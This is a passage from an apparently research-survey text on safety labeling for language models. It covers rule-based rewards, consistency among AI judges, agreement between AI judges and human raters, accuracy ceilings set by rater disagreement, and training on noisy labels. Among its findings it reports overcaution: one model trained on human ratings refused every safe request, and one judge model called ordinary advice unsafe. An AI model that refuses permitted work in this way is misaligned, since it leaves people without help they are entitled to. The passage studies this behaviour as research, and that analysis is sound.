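A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" still leaves the AI judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, raised this objection and described a more detailed method that they developed at OpenAI. They split the policy into yes/no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability *p* that each statement is true of an answer, and

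total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The researchers fit the weights so that answers that follow the policy score higher than answers that break it. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's accuracy on these statements rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on ratings from people who had labeled similar prompts for months. Researchers then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

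| Training data | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human ratings produced the safest but also the most overcautious model. The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in that data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The researchers had to add such refusals by hand. Rater disagreement was therefore probably not the main reason for the overcaution. The experiment shows that rules are easier to correct than a dataset, but it doesn't show that the AI grader's labels were more reliable than the raters'.

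In deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues, a model learns to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). Yuan and colleagues used a similar first step for GPT-5, teaching it to reason over written policies before the automatic grading began.

Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long document that explains the reasons behind them. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Paid workers still take part, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the same tasks for these workers as the Claude Opus 5 system card does.

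### Three AI judges and three people

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco wrote a separate rulebook for each category of harm. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same rulebooks to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The labels recorded whether anyone in the conversation was trying to cause or obtain harm.

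| Category | Not unanimous, people (per 1,000) | Not unanimous, AI judges (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the people split on 118 of the 392 conversations and the AI judges on 33. When three raters split on a yes/no label, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two people disagreed on an average of 20% of the conversations and any two AI judges on 5.6%. For harassment, the people split on 17 conversations and the AI judges on about 15, a difference too small to mean much.

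Some of the disagreement between human raters and AI judges came from how people categorised conversations and had little to do with harm. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which the human majority and the AI majority differed. People often marked a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and not as non-violent crime. The AI judges considered each category separately, so they could not make this mistake. Asking people about one category at a time might have reduced the disagreement.

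The rulebooks also suited the AI judges, because Berlin and Swanda had refined them until models applied them alike, but had not refined them this way with the human raters. They ran several models on conversations from outside HarmBench, found where the models disagreed, and had an AI system draft a clearer rule for a person to approve.

They also tested six models on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With a paragraph-long definition, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the full rulebook, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The improvement is probably real, but much of it came from rules that exclude fiction, hostility toward the AI and other borderline material. Models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree, and Berlin and Swanda did not correct these figures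 for chance.

### Disagreement between judge models

AI judges are much less consistent without such detailed rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o and Qwen models label answers from the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers. BeaverTails' human raters disagreed on about 18% of answers across all categories, so these models were not clearly more consistent than people. The models are old and some are small, so newer ones might do better.

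Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether answers were safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 for English answers about violence and similar topics. For answers that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, it was −0.04, even though the judges agreed 74% of the time.

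Most of this disagreement seems to come from one strict judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give it. The other five judges called most of it safe. If they had called everything safe and Haiku had called 79% unsafe, raw agreement would also have been 74%, and alpha would have been −0.15. Clearer instructions could settle whether an AI model may give financial advice.

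A single model's verdicts can also be inconsistent. When the researchers reworded each advice answer in ten ways, Haiku's safety verdicts matched 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 78%, within the range for people who judge the same hate speech twice. The comparison may slightly understate the models' consistency, because some rewordings made the advice more cautious or more enthusiastic, which could justify a different verdict.

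### How much the judge and the wording matter

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to AI judges' ratings of 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing varied the judge model, the wording of its instructions and other settings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between answers for 20.8%, the interaction between judge and answer for 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and wording for 12.4%. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

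These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, so they can't be compared directly with the DICES shares, which describe individual ratings. As with human raters, averaging over items reduces the interaction but not a judge's severity. Messing's formula therefore divides the interaction variance, but not the severity variance, by the 141 items, so in single verdicts

interaction variance / severity variance = 141 × 16.7 / 43.8 ≈ 54

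An AI judge's general strictness therefore matters most when a developer measures how safe a model is overall. When the judge labels individual answers for training, disagreements about particular answers matter far more. The ratio is imprecise because the study had only three judges and 94% of their verdicts were "safe".

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would have cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and repeating each judgment eight times would have cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

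Wording had a much larger effect in a study with a single judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that Sonnet labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Phrasing mattered more than whether the instructions asked for a step-by-step analysis or gave the judge an expert persona. Rephrasing alone changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

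The result is consistent with Messing's. His wording effect is an average over judges, and the 12.4% for judge-by-wording interaction means that a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. Zhang's large swing also comes mostly from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of answers to them that Sonnet labeled harmful changed by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10. For chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activity, the share changed by only 3 to 5 points, so wording seems to matter most where the definition of harm is least settled.

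### Agreement with human raters

Studies that compare AI judges with people report kappas from about 0.2 to 0.9. The judges are not the only reason for this spread.

The human labels that models are compared with differ in quality. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.90 on severity of harm against the majority vote of several raters from a pool of 35, and voting removes much of the noise in individual labels. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had a single rater label conversations with AI companions, and kappa between that rater and the combined verdict of six models was 0.59. The rater then revised the labels after seeing the models' verdicts, so the final labels can't serve as an independent test of the models.

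Kappa also depends on the base rate of unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), an AI judge had a kappa of 0.86 with a human rater but only 0.67 with another AI judge. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge agreed better with the person, because the human comparison used a sample with extra unsafe answers, whereas only about 20 of the 250 answers in the AI comparison were unsafe. The two AI judges agreed on 95% of those 250 answers.

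Mental health is difficult for AI judges, as it was for the psychiatrists. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge agreed with experts on 78 to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges chose the same answer as human raters in 62 to 71% of safety comparisons. On self-harm, every judge agreed with raters less than 60% of the time, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. If chance agreement is 50%, the overall range of 62 to 71% converts to kappas of 0.24 to 0.42, about the same as for two people ranking harm in BeaverTails or Safe RLHF.

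An AI judge can agree with a person about as well as another person would. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tests this on 80 examples scored from 1 to 5. AI judges gave final answers exactly the same score as a human rater 87% of the time, and two human raters matched 84% of the time. The difference is too small to show that AI judges agree with people any better or worse than people agree with each other.

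*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of the 350 conversations in DICES with the average of a large human panel. GPT-4's scores on a five-point scale correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who said "unsafe". When the scores were reduced to safe/unsafe labels, the correlation was 0.59, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because individual raters are so unreliable. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.51 put it at the 52nd percentile, so a typical rater's correlation with the average was also about 0.51. Squaring this gives a reliability of about 0.26 for one rater. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two raters would have a reliability of 0.41 and a correlation of about 0.64 with the full panel, so two typical raters together would have done slightly better than GPT-4. Current models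 may do better than the GPT-4 of 2024.

GPT-4 also differed from the raters in consistent ways. It labeled 27 conversations safe that most raters labeled unsafe, and 17 of these contained harmless-looking advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. When GPT-4 labeled a conversation unsafe and most raters labeled it safe, the disagreement usually concerned biased statements that the chatbot had made or failed to condemn. Asking GPT-4 again would not have removed these differences, because they reflect a different standard.

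### Eight evaluators on the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only 5 developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many others adopted a definition from an earlier dataset or left the definition to the automated evaluator.

To see whether this matters, they ran eight evaluators from those papers on the same 1,040 answers: a program that searches for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. The first author also labeled every answer and found 48 harmful. Agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.81 for GPT-4o with explicit criteria.

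The moderation tool agreed with the author on 92% of the answers, even though it missed 35 of the 48 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 answers, nearly all of them harmless. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers.

Some of these errors have simple causes. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other differences came from the cutoff. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a kappa of 0.65, but counting only 5s in the same scores gave 0.31.

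The choice of evaluator could reverse a conclusion. Llama 3 appeared more vulnerable to attack than Llama 2 under the moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%) but less vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% against 4.4%). The author's labels showed almost no difference. Those labels came from one person applying one criterion, so using another person's labels might have changed the order of some evaluators.

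### Why agreement may come from shared training

AI models learn from overlapping text, and some learn from other models' output, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of borderline prompts. If their mistakes are independent, they are unanimous on 73% of the prompts and unanimously wrong on 0.1%. If they all make the same mistakes, they are unanimous on every prompt and wrong on 10%. The judges in the second set look perfectly reliable but are individually no more accurate than those in the first, and taking their majority vote doesn't reduce the error rate.

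Berlin and Swanda chose judges from different companies because models from one family share biases. This reduces shared bias but may not remove it, because different companies' models still learn from much of the same public text.

Perfectly consistent ratings can also be useless. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated advice answers it had written itself. It gave every answer the same verdict in all six languages, evidently "safe", so its verdicts can't distinguish a good answer from a dangerous one.

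A few AI judges can label far more data than any group of human raters, so a mistake the judges share could spread further than one human raters share. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases and recommend checking the rules carefully and possibly combining them with human data.

### Writing the rules and checking the judge

People now influence the labels mainly by writing the rules, where a single decision can affect every label. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them published by other organisations. For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions gave different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, while two people reading the same rulebook disagreed on about 200. Changing the definition thus changed at least as many labels as changing the person,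 and usually more. For hate speech, all the definitions gave nearly the same results.

Nobody appears to have measured how reliably people write the rules that AI judges apply. Two policy teams might define non-violent crime quite differently, and an AI judge would apply either definition consistently. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of people should redevelop them.

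People must also check the AI grader, and a small number of their labels can have a large effect. Mu and colleagues refined their grader using 518 labeled answers, then used it to score answers throughout training. One mistaken label among 42,000 changes very little, but if the few researchers who label the test set share a misunderstanding, it could affect the grader's instructions and every later score.

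The checks should include answers on which the AI judges agree. Reviewing only disputed answers, as Berlin and Swanda did to improve their rulebooks, can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the eight evaluators rarely all missed the same harmful answer. This can't have happened with more than 3 of the 48 harmful answers, because one classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed only 3. But those evaluators ranged from a phrase search to GPT-4o, and judges built on similar models would probably share more mistakes.

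## The ceiling that rater disagreement puts on measured accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model, a safety classifier or an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's labels. If the labels are unreliable, even a flawless model will fail to match some of them, so measured accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. We can calculate this ceiling from agreement figures like those in earlier sections, but its meaning depends on whether raters disagree because of random error or because they hold different views.

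### Graded scores

Suppose each rating is an item's true score, meaning the average that the whole pool of raters would give it, plus an error unrelated to that score. A perfect model predicts the true scores exactly. Its correlation with the ratings is then the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Reliability is the ratio of the two variances, so

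highest possible correlation = √reliability

When Jafari and colleagues pooled all eight of their scales, one psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.269 and the average of three had 0.525. A model's correlation with these ratings therefore has a ceiling of 0.52 for one psychiatrist and 0.72 for the average of three. A model that correlated at 0.50 with one psychiatrist's ratings would be close to perfect, even though 0.50 looks mediocre.

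The pooled figures probably overstate the psychiatrists' reliability, because pooling also counts differences between the scales as real variation, such as harm scores being generally higher than boundary scores. For severity of harm alone, the ceilings are 0.43 for one psychiatrist and 0.64 for three.

A model can beat these ceilings if the same people rate every item, because differences in how harshly they rate then don't affect the correlation. If those people also labeled its training data, the model can learn their lasting opinions. Jafari and colleagues warn that reward models trained on such labels would learn raters' idiosyncrasies as well as real differences in quality. A score well above the ceiling may therefore show that the model imitates particular raters, not that it judges harm unusually well.

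Averaging the ratings of a large panel raises the ceiling to nearly 1. If one rater's label has a reliability of 0.26, the average of 100 raters' labels has a reliability of 0.97, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with that average is 0.99. GPT-4's safety scores for the DICES conversations correlated at 0.61 with the average of a large panel, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the correlation was so far below the ceiling.

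### Choices between two answers

For choices, assume that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability *a*, and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for *a* gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time in 2022, so the number under the root is 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, and the ceiling, *a*, is about 75.5%. For two-way choices, that number is also the kappa, so this ceiling also depends on the square root of reliability.

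If a single rater is right with probability a = 0.755, a perfect model would match 75.5% of single labels. It would match 85% of labels decided by a majority of three raters, because the probability that at least two of the three are right is a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

| Raters | Agreement | Ceiling, single labels | Ceiling, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, less harmful answer | 60.9% | 73% | 82% |
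| Anthropic 2022, better answer | 63% | 75.5% | 85% |
| Safe RLHF, less harmful answer | 66.5% | 79% | 88% |
| InstructGPT training raters, better answer | 72.6% | 84% | 93% |

All of these ceilings depend on the three assumptions, which are unlikely to hold exactly. Anthropic's figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not have been equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were right 66% of the time, and a perfect model would match 66% of their labels. The sample is also small, and a margin of error of five points in the agreement puts *a* anywhere from about 70% to 80%.

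Comparisons also differ in difficulty. Suppose raters are always right on 26% of them and guess on the rest. They again agree 63% of the time, but a perfect model would now match only 63% of single labels. It would also match only 63% of majority labels, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. If raters do no worse than guessing on any comparison, 63% agreement is compatible with a single-label ceiling from 63% to 75.5%. The figures in the table are therefore the most optimistic ones. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) makes the related point that using raters' average accuracy can only overestimate the benefit of majority voting.

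Shared mistakes violate the assumption that raters err independently. If dead links mislead all raters in the same tenth of comparisons and they make no other mistakes, they agree 100% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. A model that had learned the raters' mistake would match all of their labels and so score higher than one that detected the dead links, which would match only 90%.

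### When raters permanently disagree

The formula also assumes that a right answer exists. Suppose 60% of raters will always call a detailed answer to the fireworks request harmful, and 40% will always call it acceptable. Two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time, and the formula then gives each rater an accuracy of 60%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

The best single verdict is "harmful", which matches 60% of the raters. Asking 10,000 people instead of ten would measure the split more precisely but would not raise the 60%.

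Majority voting hides this limit. If 60% of people consider an item harmful, the majority of three raters will label it harmful 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters will do so 98% of the time. A model that labels such items harmful could score close to 100% against the larger panel's majority labels even though 40% of people disagree with it.

If the same 60/40 split came from random error, with every rater usually answering "harmful" but making a mistake 40% of the time, a model could match every rater's usual answer.

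### Scoring a model against individual raters

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to remove random error from a test set while keeping lasting disagreement. It defines a rater's "primary label" as the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers. The method estimates how many raters hold each primary label, then scores a model's single verdict against each of those raters instead of the majority.

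The first step is to estimate *e*, the probability that a rater gives something other than their primary label. With two possible labels, raters contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip, so

rate of self-contradiction = 2e(1 − e)

This is the agreement formula applied to one person answering twice. The bilingual hate speech raters discussed earlier changed 25.5% of their labels, so their *e* would be about 15%.

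The second step corrects the observed split. If a share *P* of raters have the primary label "toxic", the share of "toxic" labels in the data is

observed share = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

and we can solve this for *P*. Gordon and colleagues applied it to 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each rated by four to ten people. The data contained about 100,000 repeated judgments, but few for any one comment, so they grouped comments by how divided the raters were and estimated *e* for each group. Where 55 to 60% of labels were "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *e* 17.6%. A comment with 60% "toxic" labels then has a corrected split of about 65 to 35.

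The correction is small. Two raters contradict each other on such a comment 48% of the time. Inconsistency accounts for 61% of that disagreement by the ratio used in the section on repeated judgments, yet the raters would still disagree 45% of the time if neither ever slipped. Both results are correct because slips hide disagreement as well as create it. Two people with opposite views give the same label when only one of them slips. More careful raters would therefore barely raise agreement on a comment like this.

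Gordon and colleagues then tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority verdict. It scores 100% against majority labels by definition, but its accuracy against individual raters depends on the task.

| Task | Individual labels as collected | After removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of a word is intended | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What an everyday photo shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
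| How adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| How credible an article is | 49.1% | 62.6% |

Majority labels are a reasonable standard for the first two tasks but a poor one for the last. The large rise for credibility may be partly an artifact of how slips were estimated. That dataset had no repeated judgments, so Gordon and colleagues inferred slips from how well a statistical model could predict each rater's labels from patterns in all the raters' labels. For adult content, this method estimated *e* at 22.6%, while the repeated judgments gave 5.4%.

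The metric for toxicity was ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ideal classifier scored 0.697 against the labels as collected and 0.734 after the correction. A real classifier, built with a popular design from a public competition, scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 after the correction.

The ideal classifier's accuracy is the highest any classifier could achieve, but its ROC AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the maximum. The ideal classifier outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic", so it can't rank a comment that everyone finds toxic above one that 51% do. A classifier that predicted the share of raters who object would get a higher ROC AUC. The real classifier is therefore further from the limit on ROC AUC than it seems, though it appears to have almost reached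 it. Recall, the share of "toxic" primary labels that a classifier catches, can also be higher than the ideal classifier's score, and the real classifier's recall was slightly higher (0.499 against 0.494).

The correction also removes only part of the noise. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, which gave a more direct estimate of those raters' primary labels. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC, between the uncorrected score and the score based on those labels. They acknowledge that a rater who wavers might accept either verdict, in which case the method penalizes a model for a decision the rater wouldn't mind.

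A developer can raise the ceiling by deciding whose views count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", which models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury. A jury for online toxicity, for example, might include more women and Black people, who are common targets of abuse. Jurors who share a standard disagree less, so one verdict can satisfy more of them, but people outside the jury may disagree as much as before. Jafari and colleagues similarly suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can keep separate scores for each approach instead of averaging them.

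### Why a model can be better than its labels

A ceiling on measured accuracy doesn't necessarily limit the model. Suppose 80% of raters would usually prefer answer A to answer B, and each rater slips 20% of the time. The formula for the observed share gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, so 68% of the labels favour A. Slips move the share toward 50%, but they can't move it past 50% as long as the slip rate *e* is below one half. With enough comparisons, a reward model will still learn that people prefer A.

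Test scores shrink in the same way:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

If raters are wrong 24.5% of the time, as the 63% agreement implied, even a perfect model would score only 75.5%. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 68%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 73%, although both are more accurate than the people who labeled the test set. A ten-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only about five points.

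Even random slips make weak preferences harder to detect. At a rate of 24.5%, they shrink a preference's distance from 50% by about half, so detecting one that is close to even takes about four times as many labels. Slips also shrink large gaps between the reward model's scores more than small ones. With an *e* of 20%, an 80% preference gives answer A a lead of 0.75 points instead of 1.39, while a 99% preference gives it 1.35 points instead of 4.60. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but it greatly underestimates how much worse the worst ones are. That could matter when training weighs harm against helpfulness, because a very harmful answer might lose too few points to offset its usefulness. Developers could correct for this if they had estimated *e* from repeated judgments.

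Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that raters share, such as the preference for answers with dead links. Most raters are wrong on these items, so *e* in the formula is above one half and the labels favor the wrong answer overall.

Lasting disagreement has a different effect. With enough data, a reward model can correctly learn that raters split 60/40 on the fireworks answer, but the company still has to choose what the chatbot should do.

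### More items or more raters per item

With a budget of 3,000 labels, researchers could label 3,000 answers once or 1,000 answers three times. Dorner and Hardt show that labeling each answer once is better for deciding which of two safe/unsafe classifiers is more accurate.

Label errors shrink the measured gap between two classifiers. If each label is right with probability *q*, a true gap of ε is measured as (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels per answer enlarges the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5 and is 1.37 when *q* is 75.5%. Labeling three times as many answers once each reduces sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The larger test set is therefore better for comparing classifiers whenever labels are more accurate than chance. Dorner and Hardt proved this for large labeling budgets, and a computer search of nearly five billion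 combinations of settings found no meaningful exception for smaller ones.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the same advice with real ratings. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Some exceptions to Dorner and Hardt's result are likely to arise in safety testing. Their theorem assumes that new items take no effort to produce, but red-team conversations do, so getting a second opinion on an existing conversation may take less effort than producing a new one. The theorem also covers only finding the better classifier, not measuring how often it errs. It can fail when labels are less accurate on items where the better classifier is right than on items where the worse one is right. This could happen if the worse classifier had learned the raters' mistakes from training data they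 labeled. Majority voting can help in that case, but only if most raters label those items correctly.

Stanford AIMS Lab also warns that adding items doesn't help if the problem is rater disagreement. This is true of differences in how severely raters judge when the same few people judge all the extra items. The warning is too strong if each new item comes with a new rater, whose error is independent.

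The advice changes if the aim is to reproduce the whole range of opinion. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments with the same majority label, although raters lean much more clearly toward "toxic" on one. A test based on majority labels treats the comments as identical, so researchers need many ratings of each to tell them apart.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same kind of comparison as their 2026 study, described earlier, but used statistical distributions fitted to real ratings. For data resembling DICES, with 30% noise in one model, accuracy against the majority label detected the difference with 1,000 ratings, and one rater per conversation worked best. A measure that compares the full spread of labels needed only 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for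 Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible.

But 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only six conversations. That would be too few to find out whether a real model gives dangerous answers about drugs, weapons and self-harm, though it may be enough in a simulation where the worse model is equally noisy everywhere.

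The best number of raters also depends on how researchers run the simulation. In 2026, Pandita and colleagues resampled the actual DICES ratings. Even when they treated the raters of each conversation as unrelated people, measuring accuracy took 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 raters per conversation rather than one. When they accounted for the same people rating every conversation, the best number of raters for two of the measures based on the spread of labels rose from 40 to 100. In both simulations, the models gave as many answers per item as the human raters did, whereas Dorner and Hardt's classifiers gave one fixed verdict. Dorner and Hardt's result is therefore the better guide for testing a safety classifier that must either block an answer or allow it.

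Even then, researchers should first have several people rate a small sample, which Dorner and Hardt recommend for finding ambiguous instructions and checking that a typical label is right more often than wrong. Researchers also need such a sample to calculate the ceiling.

The trade-off between relabeling old examples and labeling new ones is less settled for training data. Studies cited by Dorner and Hardt found that repeated labels helped some decision-tree models when the labels were very noisy, but that new examples were better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabeling old examples became more valuable as the noise increased. These results are compatible if the best choice depends on the noise level and on how well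 a model can average out errors across similar examples.

Training a model to predict how people's judgments will split takes more raters per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset with 100 judgments per item about whether one sentence follows from another. About ten raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting the distribution of labels, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

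## Experiments that train models on noisy or disputed labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on, so researchers have deliberately reversed some of the labels in a dataset to test how many can be wrong before performance suffers. In these experiments, models perform well despite random errors until about a third of the labels are wrong. Lasting disagreement between raters is a different problem, because a model trained on their pooled labels combines their views by a voting rule that nobody chose.

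### Random errors and the final model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the final model. They trained a large reward model, treated its judgments as correct, and used it to label pairs of answers from a smaller language model, T5-Large. After making 5 to 50% of these labels wrong, they trained T5-Large on the full set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts for which the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

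When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Random labeling errors would produce roughly this pattern. If a fraction *e* of labels are wrong, detecting a weak preference takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors, so a noisy dataset is as informative as a smaller, error-free one.

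| Wrong labels | Error-free labels that 100,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 |
| 45% | 1,000 |

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each halving of the data lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 10% lowers accuracy less than one halving does, while raising it from 30% to 40% lowers accuracy as much as two halvings.

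If random error alone explained why agreement on Anthropic's labels was only 63%, about 25% of those labels would be wrong. Error rates in that range did little damage in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments tested summaries and helpful answers, not harmfulness, and used a small model, T5-Large.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's public dataset and trained two small reward models on it, DeBERTa and Gemma 2 2B. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed and fell to chance only at 50%. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving with 16% of the labels reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

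A reward model's preferences can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. When 10% of the labels were reversed, the model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened without the reversed labels, because two training runs on identical labels don't give identical models.

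When the labels carried no information, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answer rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Refusals are often short, so a reward model trained on very noisy labels might score them too low for reasons unrelated to harm.

Wu then used the noisy reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the label error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. The noisy models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

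Wu argues that real labels may already be close to the damaging level. In a related experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of answers and then justified their choices. When Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, they noticed only 9% of the time. They agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs. But Wu's "0%" condition used those same unreliable labels, so the thresholds of 16% and 33% count only the errors added to them. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 30% of all the labels at random would make about 40% of them wrong.

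Two other studies also found reward models hard to disrupt with wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared several datasets and model sizes, including with 30% of the labels reversed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. Their accuracy on the safety pairs stayed at or above 0.743 unless every label was random. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal than others. That seems to conflict with the low agreement among people who rank answers by harm, but the benchmark's pairs may be clearer than the ones raters usually see.

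| Study | Model trained | Labels | Errors added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large, final model | summaries, helpfulness | 5–50% wrong | win rate above 50% until half the labels were wrong |
| Wu | DeBERTa and Gemma 2 2B, reward models | Anthropic's choices | 0–50% reversed | accuracy 0.9 points lower at 10%, chance at 50% |
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* | reward models of several sizes | several preference datasets | 30% reversed | accuracy largely unaffected |
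| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | reward model | graded preferences | half replaced at random | average accuracy 0.757, against 0.843 without noise |

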